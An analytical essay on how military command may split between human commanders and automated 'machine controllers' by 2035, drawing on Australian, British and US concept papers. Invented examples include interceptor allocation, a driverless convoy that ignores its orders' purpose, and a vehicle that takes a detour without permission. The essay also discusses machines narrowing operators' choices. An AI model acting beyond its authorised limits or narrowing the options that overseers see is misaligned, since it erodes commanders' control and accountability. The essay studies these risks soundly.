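# Human and machine roles in military command by 2035, and trust in automated decisions

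## Command, control and the forecast for 2035

Command and control is how an armed force turns a government's purpose into the actions of particular ships, aircraft and units. Commanders decide what those units are to achieve, and staffs, controllers and communications networks coordinate the work. Generals once watched battles from nearby hills and sent orders by rider, but today they use satellite imagery and confer by video. Armed forces now have to decide how much of the judgement involved in command should pass to machines, and what would justify relying on them.

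The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* (2019) forecasts that by 2035 "tactical/operational levels are likely to involve AI and may be highly automated" (paragraph 78). Units fight engagements at the tactical level, while headquarters at the operational level above it plan a campaign and coordinate its forces. The paragraph concludes that relationship building is therefore needed so that people have confidence in decisions and trust force elements to carry them out. A force element is anything a commander can give a task, such as a patrol, a destroyer, a fighter aircraft or a drone.

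### What kind of forecast it is

The forecast has less support than its date suggests. It appears under the heading "Personnel", in a list of what the force would need to work in a new way. Squadron Leader Robert Vine, Kate Goodridge-Griffiths and Dafydd Jones, the concept's three named authors, gave no probability for "likely", no definition of "highly automated" and no evidence, such as an engineering estimate, for either half of the claim. The list came out of workshops, and they offered it to planners as an indication of what future command and control would require. They also chose not to limit their ideas to what current or predicted computing and communications would allow, because they wanted to set out a philosophy that later equipment would have to realise.

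Vice Admiral David Johnston, then Vice Chief of the Defence Force, wrote in the foreword that a programme of joint experiments had tested the concept and found it fit for purpose. That finding is relevant to the proposed organisation of command but not to the 2035 date, which looks like a planning horizon because the drafters took their picture of future war from an Australian study, *Future Operating Environment 2035*. They also listed the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future of Command and Control* (2017), which has the same horizon, as a primary source. The ministry's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) has that horizon too, but it covers only the era of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

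British planners have since withdrawn the 2017 paper, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) looks ahead only to about 2030. They consider anything later "highly speculative", because changes in technology and the operating environment will probably overturn today's assumptions within the decade. This is a fair objection to any confident statement about 2035, though fast change could also bring automation early. The Australian sentence is best read as a planning assumption, something that officers in 2019 thought it prudent to prepare for.

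### Command, control and the levels of war

Command is the lawful authority of a military superior to decide what subordinates are to achieve, with accountability for the result. In Australia, section 9 of the Defence Act 1903 gives command of the whole Australian Defence Force to one officer, the Chief of the Defence Force, who assigns parts of that authority to others. Under the force's current doctrine, *Command* (2024), everyone who holds such authority is accountable for what happens while they are in command, whether or not they knew of it, contributed to it or were at fault.

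Control, as the 2019 concept defines it, is the coordination of forces to achieve what command has decided, such as settling which aircraft covers which sector and which ship engages which missile. This definition was meant to allow a person or machine without command authority to exercise control. Under it, a machine that coordinates other force elements on a commander's behalf is a controller (here, a machine controller). Australia's main text on command, the 2024 doctrine, still uses the older definition, close to NATO's, in which control is itself an authority that a commander exercises.

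Australian doctrine divides command into levels but acknowledges that they overlap. At the strategic level, above the tactical and operational levels in the forecast, the Chief of the Defence Force organises military power for national ends. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence argued that the levels are a product of industrial-age war, that the operational level in particular has become compressed and blurred, and that many tactical decisions may have to move up to the strategic level in a confrontation short of open war. If the British planners were right, placing AI at the "tactical/operational levels" confines it less than it seems to. For example, jamming a radar near a disputed coast is a tactical act that may start a crisis.

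### Intent, and how much to add to it

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Under Australian doctrine, commanders are supposed to write their own and, where possible, deliver it in person. Under the same doctrine, anything longer than a few brief paragraphs is probably too long, because subordinates must be able to remember it when the plan has failed and no new order has come.

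Commanders choose how much direction to give their subordinates. Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. Prescriptive command means giving them detailed instructions that leave little discretion. The Australian Defence Force treats the two as ends of a spectrum and as different ways of handling uncertainty. A prescriptive commander gathers information and plans in detail to reduce the uncertainty. A commander using mission command accepts it and lets the person on the spot respond.

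Lieutenant General John Monash let his subordinates shape the plan at Hamel, in northern France, in 1918, but kept tight control of its execution. He wanted tanks to open the attack. His subordinates preferred an infantry assault behind a creeping artillery barrage, with tanks in support, and he gave way because he thought officers would do better with a plan of their own. After issuing the orders, he visited battalion commanders three levels below him to make sure they understood their parts. Once the fighting began, he allowed no departure from the plan, and his corps took its objectives in 93 minutes.

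Australian doctrine favours mission command but accepts prescriptive command where a miscalculation could be calamitous and, usually, in offensive cyber operations. It also notes that distrustful organisations drift towards prescriptive command. This matters for the forecast because mission command was extended in 2019 to controllers of every kind, including machines. A force that does not trust its machine controllers will presumably restrict them with detailed instructions and lose the speed it wanted from them.

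### Four degrees of human involvement

Under the Australian Defence Force's 2019 concept, a human commander sets a machine's goals, priorities and forbidden actions, and decides how closely people will take part in its work. The concept offers four categories as examples. In practice they differ most in what happens when the person is absent, distracted or too slow. The last column of the table lists these outcomes, which are inferred from the definitions.

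| Degree | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Full human control | Controls every aspect of the machine's function | The machine does nothing |
| Human in the loop | Performs the functions that complete each task | The task stays unfinished |
| Human on the loop | May stop or change the task before it is complete | The task runs to completion |
| Human starts the loop | Sets limits and launches the machine | After launch, the task runs to completion within those limits |

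The large step is from "in the loop", where the machine needs an operator's approval to act, to "on the loop", where it acts unless the operator intervenes. A tired operator who is slow to respond delays the work in the first role, but in the second lets the machine's planned action go ahead.

How much control a person on the loop has also depends on the time available to intervene. The drafters' example of a job for a machine controller is activity in the electromagnetic spectrum, where each side tries to jam and deceive the other's radars and radios. They doubted that people could keep pace there with an enemy operating at machine speed. An operator who is formally allowed to intervene but has half a second to notice, understand and act has, in practice, only started the loop.

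The forecast leaves open which kind of command system will be usual in 2035. "Highly automated" could describe systems as different as a headquarters where software drafts every order and an officer approves each one, and a missile defence that runs unattended once someone has switched it on.

### Automated and autonomous

Some of the vagueness comes from the word "automated". The drafters warned that Australian Defence had no standard definitions for AI and related terms, and wrote their own glossary, borrowing partly from British and American documents. The glossary defines an automated system as one that takes inputs from sensors and follows fixed "if x, then y" rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system pursues a set objective without guidance from anyone else, weighing probabilities to choose among alternatives. Its overall activity will be predictable,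 but its individual actions may not be.

In an invented example, a ship's warning system sounds an alarm if an aircraft is close, is approaching fast and sends no friendly identification signal. A tester can try all eight combinations of these three yes-or-no conditions in an afternoon, and can read the rule to confirm that it treats the twentieth aircraft the same way as the first. A second system is given the goal of keeping missiles away from the ship, and chooses between manoeuvring, jamming, launching decoys and firing. With twenty objects in view, each in one of ten distinguishable states, it may face 10<sup>20</sup> different situations. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Testers can therefore try only a sample, and they have no short rule to read that covers the rest.

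Fixed rules can be predictable and still wrong. The alarm will sound every time for an airliner with a broken transponder. The glossary's distinction is also less clear than it looks, because a trained neural network with its settings frozen can give the same output for the same input too, yet nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will output in a new case. The important difference for a commander is whether someone can examine the rules beforehand. If no one can, the commander is relying on the machine in situations that nobody has tried.

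The concept calls such reliance trust and observed that forces currently build it through training, education, experience and proven performance. It said AI systems should go through something similar, exercising alongside people much as new personnel do. It also said it expected specialists to keep retraining the algorithms on new data for as long as the force used them. These two aims are in tension, because retraining produces a new version of a system, while the record of good performance comes from the old one.

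Their list of the concept's vulnerabilities also has a gap. It includes too little trust, which would keep the force from fully exploiting its machines, but omits too much trust. Rejecting advice from a machine that is reliable enough to follow is called algorithm aversion, and relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants is called automation bias. The useful aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand.

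The glossary also shows how modest the forecast is if read literally. It counts algorithms as part of AI and defines an algorithm as a clear process or set of rules for calculation or problem-solving. By that definition, any computer that calculates where to point a gun already brings AI to the tactical level, and "highly automated" would mean only having a great many fixed rules. The rest of the concept describes something more ambitious, machine controllers that work from a commander's intent. The call for relationship building doesn't make much sense without that reading.

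### One decision, from Cabinet to a destroyer

Suppose the Australian Cabinet decides to protect a group of warships from air and missile attack, a mission the 2019 concept uses as an example. The chain of authority below comes from the 2024 doctrine, and the last three steps add the concept's idea of control. At every step, someone has to rely on a judgement they cannot fully check.

1. Cabinet and the Minister for Defence direct the Chief of the Defence Force to conduct the operation and authorise the use of force. Ministers rely on the Chief's advice about whether the force can do it.
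2. The Chief assigns theatre command, the authority to run a campaign, usually to the Chief of Joint Operations. The Chief of the Defence Force now relies on that officer's view of which forces to commit and how much risk to run.
3. The Chief of Joint Operations appoints the commander of a joint task force, which combines units from more than one service, and assigns the mission and the forces. The appointing officer relies on the new commander to read the purpose correctly, and to report if the forces are too few.
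4. In a large operation the task force commander gives missile defence to a component commander, along with a statement of intent. Each relies on the other's understanding of a few paragraphs.
5. The component commander leaves the "how" to a controller, by default a mobile operations centre. People, machines or both may do the work there. The commander sets priorities and limits and chooses a degree of human involvement, then relies on the controller to match radars, aircraft and ships to threats.
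6. The controller assigns an incoming missile to a destroyer. The ship's captain relies on the controller's picture of the sky, including its labels for friend and enemy. The controller relies on the captain to engage, or to report that the ship cannot.
7. An attack destroys the operations centre. Control spreads among the surviving units, and if the destroyer has the fullest picture it may direct most of the others until a better-placed unit takes over. Aircraft crews must now rely on a controller that they were not following a minute earlier.

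Every commander in the chain also relies on reports from subordinates. The Australian Defence Force requires subordinates to "backbrief", or explain to the commander what they understand and what they are doing. It warns that if they don't, the commander directs an imaginary battle instead of the one the subordinate is fighting.

The forecast concerns the lower part of this chain. A minister who relies on the Chief of the Defence Force, or a Chief who relies on a task force commander, is judging a person who has a known career and can answer questions. From the fifth step down, crews may by 2035 be relying on the judgement of an autonomous system, and they may have seconds to decide whether to follow it.

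## Which decisions stay with people and which pass to machines

In 2019 the Australian Defence Force proposed separating command from control, so that units could change controllers during a fight. Under this arrangement, called "Hierarchical Command – Agile Control", commanders would keep fixed places in a hierarchy, while coordination of units could move from an operations centre to a ship, an aircraft or a machine.

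### Why, what and how

Under the concept, the government says why it wants an operation. Commanders decide what their forces must achieve, turning that purpose into missions such as defending ships from air attack, keeping a sea lane open or securing an area. Controllers decide how to carry out each mission by matching ships, aircraft and ground units to its tasks.

People already do this work without being commanders. Air battle managers, for example, direct fighters from radar screens, and principal warfare officers run a warship's sensors and weapons in a fight. The Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine gives an older example from the Battle of Britain in 1940. Operations staff combined reports from radars and observers into one picture of the sky, and sector controllers guided fighters towards the German aircraft. A sector controller could tell a pilot where to fly without commanding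 the pilot's squadron. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, was responsible for the whole system.

The 2019 concept aims to remove a weakness in current practice. A few headquarters make most of the decisions, so an enemy can paralyse a force by destroying them, cutting their links or flooding them with information, some of it false. The concept considers letting command move between units, which modern communications would permit, but rejects the idea because it would weaken unity of command and leave people less sure who was in charge.

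They also argued that armed groups such as the Taliban won tactical successes through agile control but failed strategically because no formal command held fighters accountable for atrocities. The Taliban retook power in Afghanistan in 2021, two years after the concept came out, so the example no longer supports the argument.

Under the concept, machines may control but never command, for two reasons. Command provides accountability for the use of force, through a recognised chain that leads to a lawful authority. It also requires creative thinking, which, according to the concept, decision-support systems could not supply on their own. Better software could undermine the claim about creativity but not the one about accountability, which depends on whom a minister or a court can hold to account.

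### Mission layers and the loss of an operations centre

A mission layer sets out who may direct whom in one mission. Planners list the units assigned to the mission and every control relationship they would accept among them, though only some are in force at a given moment. A frigate might take direction from an operations centre in the morning and from a destroyer in the afternoon without a new order from headquarters, because the layer already allowed both.

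Units may switch which of them gives directions because one has a better picture of the enemy, or because a communications link or headquarters has been lost. Switching can also speed up the work, reduce the risk of an unintended effect, or confuse an enemy trying to find out which unit is in charge.

The concept's main example is an air and missile defence layer. It contains fighters, an E-7 airborne radar aircraft, infrared satellites, long-range and ground-based radars, an army air defence regiment, a frigate, a destroyer and a mobile operations centre.

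1. At the start, control runs through the operations centre, where one staff can allocate tasks efficiently.
2. The force loses the centre, and the surviving units begin to direct one another. They give up some efficiency, but they can act quickly and the enemy no longer has a single headquarters to hit.
3. The units expect an attack on the group of warships. The destroyer's crew understand the situation best and have the means to coordinate a response, so they take over most of the control as "scene of action controller".
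4. The destroyer keeps the job until the situation changes, or until a unit better equipped for control has built up enough understanding to take it.

The third step assumes that the first unit to respond will understand the situation best for a while. This is reasonable for a destroyer with a powerful radar, but risky if an enemy has filled the destroyer's screens with false targets, because the crew would then take control based on false information.

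Units must also agree on which of them has the best picture of the situation. The drafters expected each unit to know enough about the others to see when it should take control. They also thought people would struggle to follow the changing relationships without an autonomous system to track them and suggest changes. Software would therefore help to choose the controller even in a force whose controllers were all human.

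Evidence that forces can reorganise like this under pressure is thin, and comes from slower events. The UK Ministry of Defence described two of them in 2017. In Helmand, Afghanistan, in 2010–11, an informal network formed inside a task force and coped with a complex situation while the official structure became increasingly irrelevant. US Southern Command replaced its traditional staff branches with directorates built around missions in 2008. During the response to the Haiti disaster in 2010, its commander restored the old branches within a week, partly because the new organisation was weak at planning future operations and at communicating with subordinate commands. The people involved in these events had days or months to reorganise, while crews under missile attack may have a minute.

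### A machine in the destroyer's place

Suppose the unit with the best picture of the situation is an uncrewed ship, and its software becomes the scene of action controller, directing crewed ships and aircraft. The concept's rules would then divide decisions between people and machines roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which radar follows which missile | The machine |
| Which ship or aircraft engages a missile, and with what weapon | The machine, within the commander's limits |
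| When to hand control to a better-placed unit | The machine and the other units in the layer |
| Whether to defend the ships at all, and when to stop | The commander |
| What the machine must never do, such as fire into a civil air route | The commander |
| Whether a person must approve each engagement | The commander |
| Whether to call a frigate away from another mission | Unclear, because commanders and controllers share the allocation of units |

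The commander is supposed to grant more or less autonomy according to the situation and the risk of an undesirable action. But the concept does not settle what a destroyer captain should do when a machine's direction looks wrong. Under the concept, units might disagree so badly that they stop working together, and no central arbitrator would give strong direction on tasks. The proposed remedy is clear intent, ranked priorities and a culture of cooperation. But a captain with only seconds to decide has no time to argue over a direction, as two human controllers could by radio, and can only follow the machine or ignore it.

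A second example in the concept comes close to putting a machine in charge of other units. A patrol in a city receives more support than it can manage, so it hands control of several supporting units to an uncrewed aircraft system and keeps control of a frigate providing gunfire. The concept does not specify whether the aircraft's operators or its software would control those units. This makes a large difference because operators can ask the patrol what it needs most.

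### When "how" settles "what"

The scheme's weak point is its assumption that choosing how to do something does not affect what to achieve. In a hypothetical case, a commander tells the machine controller to defend a transport and a frigate, and to put the transport first. Four missiles approach, two aimed at each ship, and the machine has six interceptors. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, and any missile that gets through hits its ship.

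| Plan | Interceptors per missile aimed at the transport | Interceptors per missile aimed at the frigate | Chance of a hit on the transport | Chance of a hit on the frigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 1 | 17% | 51% |
| Concentrate | 3 | 0 | 5% | 100% |

Both plans obey the commander by putting the transport first, but the frigate's crew have about an even chance of escaping a hit under one plan and no chance under the other. The machine chooses between the plans, although officially it decides only how to carry out the mission.

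Under the concept, commanders guide a machine by setting priorities and listing allowed and forbidden actions, so a person has chosen the range of outcomes that the machine may produce. Human controllers also work this way. A principal warfare officer who runs short of interceptors faces the same choice between the ships, and nobody concludes that the officer has taken over command.

This answer works well when the commander has foreseen the problem. They could add a rule that at least one interceptor must go to every incoming missile, which eliminates the "concentrate" plan and leaves the machine little of importance to decide.

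Rules keep a choice in human hands only as far as a human anticipated it. If seven missiles arrive and the machine has six interceptors left, no plan satisfies the commander's rule. The commander could write another rule for that case, and another for the case after it, but the drafters themselves wrote that "if this, then that" arrangements cover only some contingencies and cannot make a force truly proactive. They wanted controllers that could cope with surprise, so rules are weakest at preserving human choice in the situations the drafters cared about most.

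A human controller can at least recognise a gap in the rules. Australian doctrine expects subordinates to ask whether an action serves the higher commander's purpose, to follow ethical principles and their own conscience, and to consult the commander if time permits. Engineers could program a machine to alert someone when no plan meets its limits. But British planners warned in 2017 that automated systems tend either to fail catastrophically outside their design limits or to recognise those limits and hand over to "an insufficiently engaged human", typically at the point of highest stress.

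Conflicts can also arise when one unit serves two missions. In the Australian concept, the frigate that helps defend against missiles is also part of the mission to secure an area ashore, and can support the patrol there with gunfire. If the machine moves the frigate to meet the missiles, the patrol may lose that support. The commander's ranking of missions is meant to resolve such conflicts, but a general ranking is not enough to decide a case where the frigate would improve the ships' chances only slightly and the patrol cannot survive without it.

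A machine can also influence decisions that formally remain with people. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that operators who choose among options prepared by a machine have less room for judgement than they seem to, because the machine has narrowed the choice before they see it. They write that early AI systems for surveillance and reconnaissance have already had this effect, but they name no system and give no measurements. The mechanism is still plausible, since in the air defence case a commander deciding whether to continue the mission would depend on the machine controller for the count of incoming missiles and remaining interceptors.

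The separation therefore works for a decision such as which radar follows which missile, where the alternatives usually make little difference to anyone's safety, but not for one where the permitted plans differ in who is likely to die. A commander who wants to keep decisions of the second kind has to reserve them for people according to their consequences, for instance by requiring a person to approve any plan that leaves a ship undefended. However, a missile may arrive while the machine waits for approval.

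### What Australian doctrine has adopted

Australia has not written agile control into its main text on command, the 2024 doctrine, whose chapter on the theory of control (chapter 4) does not use the term. The doctrine keeps the older definition of control as a commander's own authority, so software that assigns interceptors is only a tool the commander uses to exercise control. The software lacks the delegated authority that a machine controller would have under the 2019 concept.

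The doctrine allows some of the same flexibility in other forms. Several layers of control may exist at once, last for different periods and report to different commanders. Subordinate commanders may settle matters among themselves, and their superior can approve the result by staying silent. The doctrine also warns that too much control inhibits agility. But a layer in the doctrine is an authority that someone holds for a time, whereas in the 2019 concept it is a set of possible relationships among units. The doctrine's lateral decisions are also made between human commanders.

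The doctrine states that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". It mentions judgement, creativity and leadership but does not explain why no machine could ever exercise judgement, so the claim is closer to a statement of principle than an argument.

The chapter on control gives a more practical limit. Commanders may authorise staff officers and subordinate leaders to set measures such as boundaries and airspace restrictions, but they should not delegate their intent, mission statement, planning guidance or the list of information they most need. An inspector could find out whether a commander or software wrote a mission statement much more easily than whether an action is one that only humans can perform.

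The 2019 concept is about the force after 2035, while the doctrine is for officers serving now. The doctrine's omission of agile control is therefore not a rejection of it, and Australia has time to change its approach.

### Rival designs and their dates

British and American writers divide the work between people and machines differently. Students at the US Army War College examined which forms of human-machine teaming would be feasible, useful and ethically acceptable through 2040, a question posed by the general in charge of Army Futures Command. Their report, *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040* (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), gives the answer as a set of probabilities. Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University but write in their own names, propose a model called SYNTHComm (Synthesized Command and Control), which combines human and machine work at five levels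 of autonomy.

| Source | Period | What machines would do | Level | How confident the writers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Defence Force, 2019 | After 2035 | Coordinate units during operations | Mainly tactical | Expect AI to be capable of it; no probability |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017, withdrawn | To 2035 | Most headquarters staff work, at the most advanced of five stages | Operational | Call that stage "aspirational" |
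| UK Ministry of Defence, 2025 | To about 2030 | Analyse information, propose steps in a campaign, check reasoning | Mainly operational | Cite research that such tools are plausible |
| Adams and colleagues, 2023 | By 2040 | Replace or assist many staff officers, with people mostly on the loop | Tactical headquarters | 71–85% for people mostly on the loop, 56–70% for the change to staff officers; "moderate" confidence in the analysis |
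| Annett and Giordano, 2026 | No date | Anything from analysis to self-directed action, according to mission and risk | Not specified | Offer a proposal and no forecast |

British planners wrote more cautiously in 2025 than in 2017. Their 2017 paper set out five stages of headquarters development. In the fourth, which they considered achievable at the time, software agents work alongside staff to support the commander's decisions. In the fifth, agents that learn from experience do most of the staff work under human supervision. The planners gave no date for the fifth stage but thought it might prove essential in cyberspace, where decisions follow one another very quickly.

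In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence still expected software to replace some of the staff's effort, but its stated aim was to improve human thinking while keeping a person in overall control and accountable. It called relying solely on autonomous systems for military decisions an unlikely and unwanted legal outcome. The change may be partly due to the shorter timeframe, since a plan for 2030 has less room for ambition than one for 2035.

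Britain and Australia also give machines different kinds of work. One tool in the 2025 British paper would suggest "decisive conditions", the intermediate results a campaign needs to reach its end state, and a person would then decide. Australia would treat these conditions as part of what to achieve and leave the final decision on them to people, but it would let software decide how to achieve them. A British commander could therefore examine a proposal before acting on it, while an Australian commander might have to trust the system beforehand and learn afterwards what it had done.

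Adams and colleagues are the only ones in the table to give a probability for their forecast, but the forecast deserves less weight than that precision suggests. They worked on it from October 2022 to April 2023 alongside their other courses, said they were not experts in the subject, and averaged the group's judgements to produce their scores. To support their finding on command and control, they cite the rapid growth of large language models, an Intel executive's expectation that 6G networks will arrive around 2030, and IBM's hopes for a new kind of chip. Some of this evidence comes from companies with products to sell, and it concerns whether the equipment will exist, so it is little help in predicting whether commanders will let the equipment act.

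The prediction that machines will replace or augment many staff officers could also come true without any machine making a decision, because an officer who uses a software assistant counts as "augmented". The forecast that people will mostly be on the loop is a stronger claim, because machines would then act unless someone intervened. However, that forecast is for 2040, so it only indirectly supports the Australian expectation for 2035.

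SYNTHComm comes closest to reserving decisions for people based on the consequences. Commanders would adjust a machine's autonomy to the mission and its risks, and the machine would have to stop for a person at set thresholds of escalation and keep decision logs that others could audit. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when risks are high and allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. They give no rule for situations that are both high-risk and urgent, such as a missile attack on a crewed ship. The checkpoints also pose a practical difficulty, because a machine can stop at a threshold of escalation only if someone has described that threshold in terms its sensors and software can detect.

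## How a commander's intent reaches a machine

Commanders write their intent for people, who already know much of what the text leaves out. An army captain needs no reminder that a bridge on the map may have collapsed, that a hospital needs blood sooner than tents, or that an order to hurry does not permit driving through a crowd. A machine controller has such knowledge only if its engineers, its training data or the order itself supplies it.

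### What people add to an order

Under Australian Defence Force doctrine, the purpose in a commander's intent explains how the operation serves the higher commander's plan, so that subordinates can see why it matters beyond their own task. The method states, in no more than a paragraph, what the whole force must accomplish to reach the end state.

A statement of intent can be short because subordinates fill the gaps. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, saw German mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agreed to serve the superior's intent and the superior agreed to allow wide freedom in how to do so. Boyd also thought the system's secret lay in what the two left unstated, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recounts. Officers need preparation to work with so much unstated. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, by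 the US Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), describes how Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke selected and trained Prussian officers in the nineteenth century who could predict one another's actions without communicating.

Under Australian doctrine, subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation. They then have a duty to act to achieve the mission's purpose, weighing the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the force. If they cannot reach the commander, or the opportunity is about to pass, they act first and report as soon as they can. The doctrine treats neglecting an opportunity as a worse fault than an honest error of judgement.

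In a backbrief, a subordinate tells the commander how they plan to carry out an order, so that a misreading can be caught before anyone acts on it. Suppose a commander wants an enemy column delayed until noon, and a captain replies, "I'll hold the bridge until noon." The captain has mistaken holding the bridge for the goal, when blowing it up at dawn might delay the column better. The commander would not have learned this if the captain had said "understood" or repeated the order word for word.

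### A convoy order for a machine

Suppose that in 2035 a machine controller directs a convoy of twelve driverless trucks, two of them loaded with blood, and an escort of two drones and four armed uncrewed vehicles. The commander gives this invented intent:

> The field hospital will run out of blood at dawn, and this convoy must arrive before then so that the surgeons can keep operating. Keep attackers away from the trucks without endangering the people who live along the river road. By dawn I want the trucks at the hospital and the road open for tomorrow's convoy.

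The three sentences give the purpose, the method and the end state. A staff officer and an engineer might turn them into the instructions below.

| What the machine needs | Instruction | What the translators had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Bring at least ten of the twelve trucks to the hospital by 05:00 | How many trucks count as success, and when dawn is |
| Priorities | Avoid harm to residents; then deliver the trucks; then keep the road open; then preserve the escort | The order, including that the escort comes last |
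| Forbidden actions | Never fire at anyone who is not attacking the convoy, or within 100 metres of an occupied house | What "endangering" means in practice |
| Area | Stay within one kilometre of the river road | How far a detour may go |
| Time | Operate from 22:00 to 06:00 | How long the machine's authority lasts |
| Conditions for stopping | Cease fire if confidence that a target is an attacker falls below 95 per cent | How much doubt is too much |
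| Conditions for calling back | Contact the commander before leaving the area or if the delay exceeds 30 minutes; if the link fails, continue within the limits | Which problems deserve the commander's attention, and what to do without an answer |

The commander made none of the decisions in the last column. Some of the instructions also depend on what the machine can detect. A decoy could meet even the 95 per cent threshold, because the software's confidence measures how well an image matches its training data. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) describes how a sensor could report 95 per cent confidence that it had found an enemy truck when the enemy had only put out cardboard wheels.

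At 02:00 the convoy reaches a damaged bridge, and jamming has cut its link to the commander. If the convoy's bridging vehicle repairs the bridge, all twelve trucks would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the hospital together by 05:00. The two trucks carrying the blood are light enough to use a ford three kilometres upstream. With half the escort, they would have a 90 per cent chance of arriving in time, but the other ten would have only a 40 per cent chance because they would wait for the repair with less protection.

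The machine keeps the convoy together and waits. Its objective counts trucks, so a 60 per cent chance of success scores higher than a 40 per cent chance. The ford is also outside its permitted area. A human subordinate who remembered the first sentence of the intent would probably have sent the blood across the ford. The staff officer and the engineer translated the method and the end state reasonably well, but they left out the purpose, which was the only reason to treat two of the trucks differently.

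A rule to deliver the blood first and a longer permitted detour would have solved the problem. But someone has to foresee a case before writing a rule for it, as with the interceptors in the missile attack. The sentence about the surgeons covers the case even if nobody has foreseen it, which is most of what people gain from knowing a purpose.

An ordinary backbrief might have missed the mistake, because "at least ten trucks at the hospital by 05:00" sounds right and a busy commander would probably approve it. Asking the machine what it would do in particular cases would be more useful. If the commander had asked which trucks it would send when only two could get through, and the machine had answered that two trucks would not meet the objective, the staff could have corrected the instructions before departure.

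### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes something similar on a larger scale. Before a mission, a commander works through the decisions a machine might make and records what it may do in an "advance control directive". She modelled this on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. She intends it for machines that people cannot supervise well during a mission because they act too fast (as in cyber defence), act too slowly to hold anyone's attention (as on a long undersea patrol), or operate in swarms too large to follow.

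A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, operational specialists, and experts in simulation, decision-making and technology. They would run the machine through simulated missions at a pace people can follow, slowing the cyber defence and speeding up the undersea patrol. They would use the results to set the machine's options, the conditions that trigger each one and the sequence of actions to follow. They would also check that the machine had received its orders and interpreted them correctly, so the simulation would double as a backbrief. The commander who signs the directive needs to know the system intimately. More senior commanders would need a summary of its main decision points, and Devitt suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

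Her indicative list of contents has nine items, four of which overlap with the convoy instructions: the missions authorised and their parameters, the terrain and weather in which the machine can work, its legal obligations, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. The other five are a description of the machine, safety procedures, plans for recovering it if it is damaged, the records it must keep for later review, and a division of responsibility between the manufacturer, who designed some of its functions, and the commander, who authorised others.

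After launch, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for them. It can adjust to changes such as a loss of fuel that shortens its range, and it sends its record to the commander when communications return. Devitt writes that the system will not be able to change its mind or deviate from the authorised actions. This is a reasonable expectation of software with fixed rules, but testers would have to establish it for a system that chooses its own actions. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and she accepts that a directive may not fully explain emergent behaviour, which nobody designed.

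Devitt bases her claim about responsibility on the common philosophical view that people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, knew the circumstances and were able to act as they intended. An operator watching a machine that acts in milliseconds can hardly meet these conditions. A commander who has spent days in simulation with expert advice could meet them before launch, and investigators could later compare the machine's actions with the directive. Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have a directive, but not that any particular weapon is justified. She leaves the specific legal requirements and limits to others.

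The argument is convincing for results that the commander examined or could reasonably have foreseen. It is weaker for the broken bridge if nobody simulated one. Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent also gives reason for caution. She cites evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no earlier conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. She answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. If so, directives will work best for narrow jobs, such as her example of smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and worst where a commander most wants initiative.

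### A vehicle that exceeds its limit

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) credit Devitt with the term but use it differently. They want a commander to delegate authority to a machine by giving it an intent, much as with a human subordinate, and they expect the machine to show initiative.

A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. Enemy air defences keep aircraft away, so a commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, with estimates of time, exposure and energy use, and the commander picks one that runs partly under trees. The commander's spoken order puts concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above nominal limits, and it must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. The vehicle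 then gives a backbrief confirming the mission, the route and the main constraints.

On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3 per cent and is within its authority. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without permission. The message arrives when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves.

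Under Australian doctrine, a human subordinate who had lost contact should do the same, and Hepworth and colleagues present it as a success. But the story also shows how much a short order can leave open. They treat 5 per cent as a limit on the vehicle's authority, although the commander told it only to notify and never said whether it should wait for a reply. An engineer would also have to decide whether the 2–3 per cent already lost counted towards the 5. The backbrief settled neither question, because the vehicle listed its constraints without explaining what it would do when one applied. The writers also chose the ending, so the story cannot show that a real vehicle would choose equally well.

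### Playbooks and plain language

A playbook makes orders less ambiguous because the commander chooses from a list of rehearsed plays instead of giving an open order. In *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, a report by students at the US Army War College, Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024) think "tactical playbooks" are likely to suit a force of people and machines best. They quote Jaclyn Hoke, a manager at the defence company Collins Aerospace, who compares the human to a quarterback in American football calling a play, which the systems should then understand and carry out. Her view is weak evidence because her company has an interest in selling such systems.

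Playbooks still have practical merit. The convoy might have a play called "split at obstacle", in which the most urgent cargo goes ahead with half the escort while the rest waits. Engineers would have tested the details and operators would have practised them, so those three words would leave less room for misreading than a newly written paragraph. A called play seems closer to prescriptive command, because its writer has already decided how the machines will act, although Frazier and colleagues call playbooks a dramatic extension of mission command. A machine that could switch plays as conditions changed would have some initiative, but it could choose only among actions that people had prepared.

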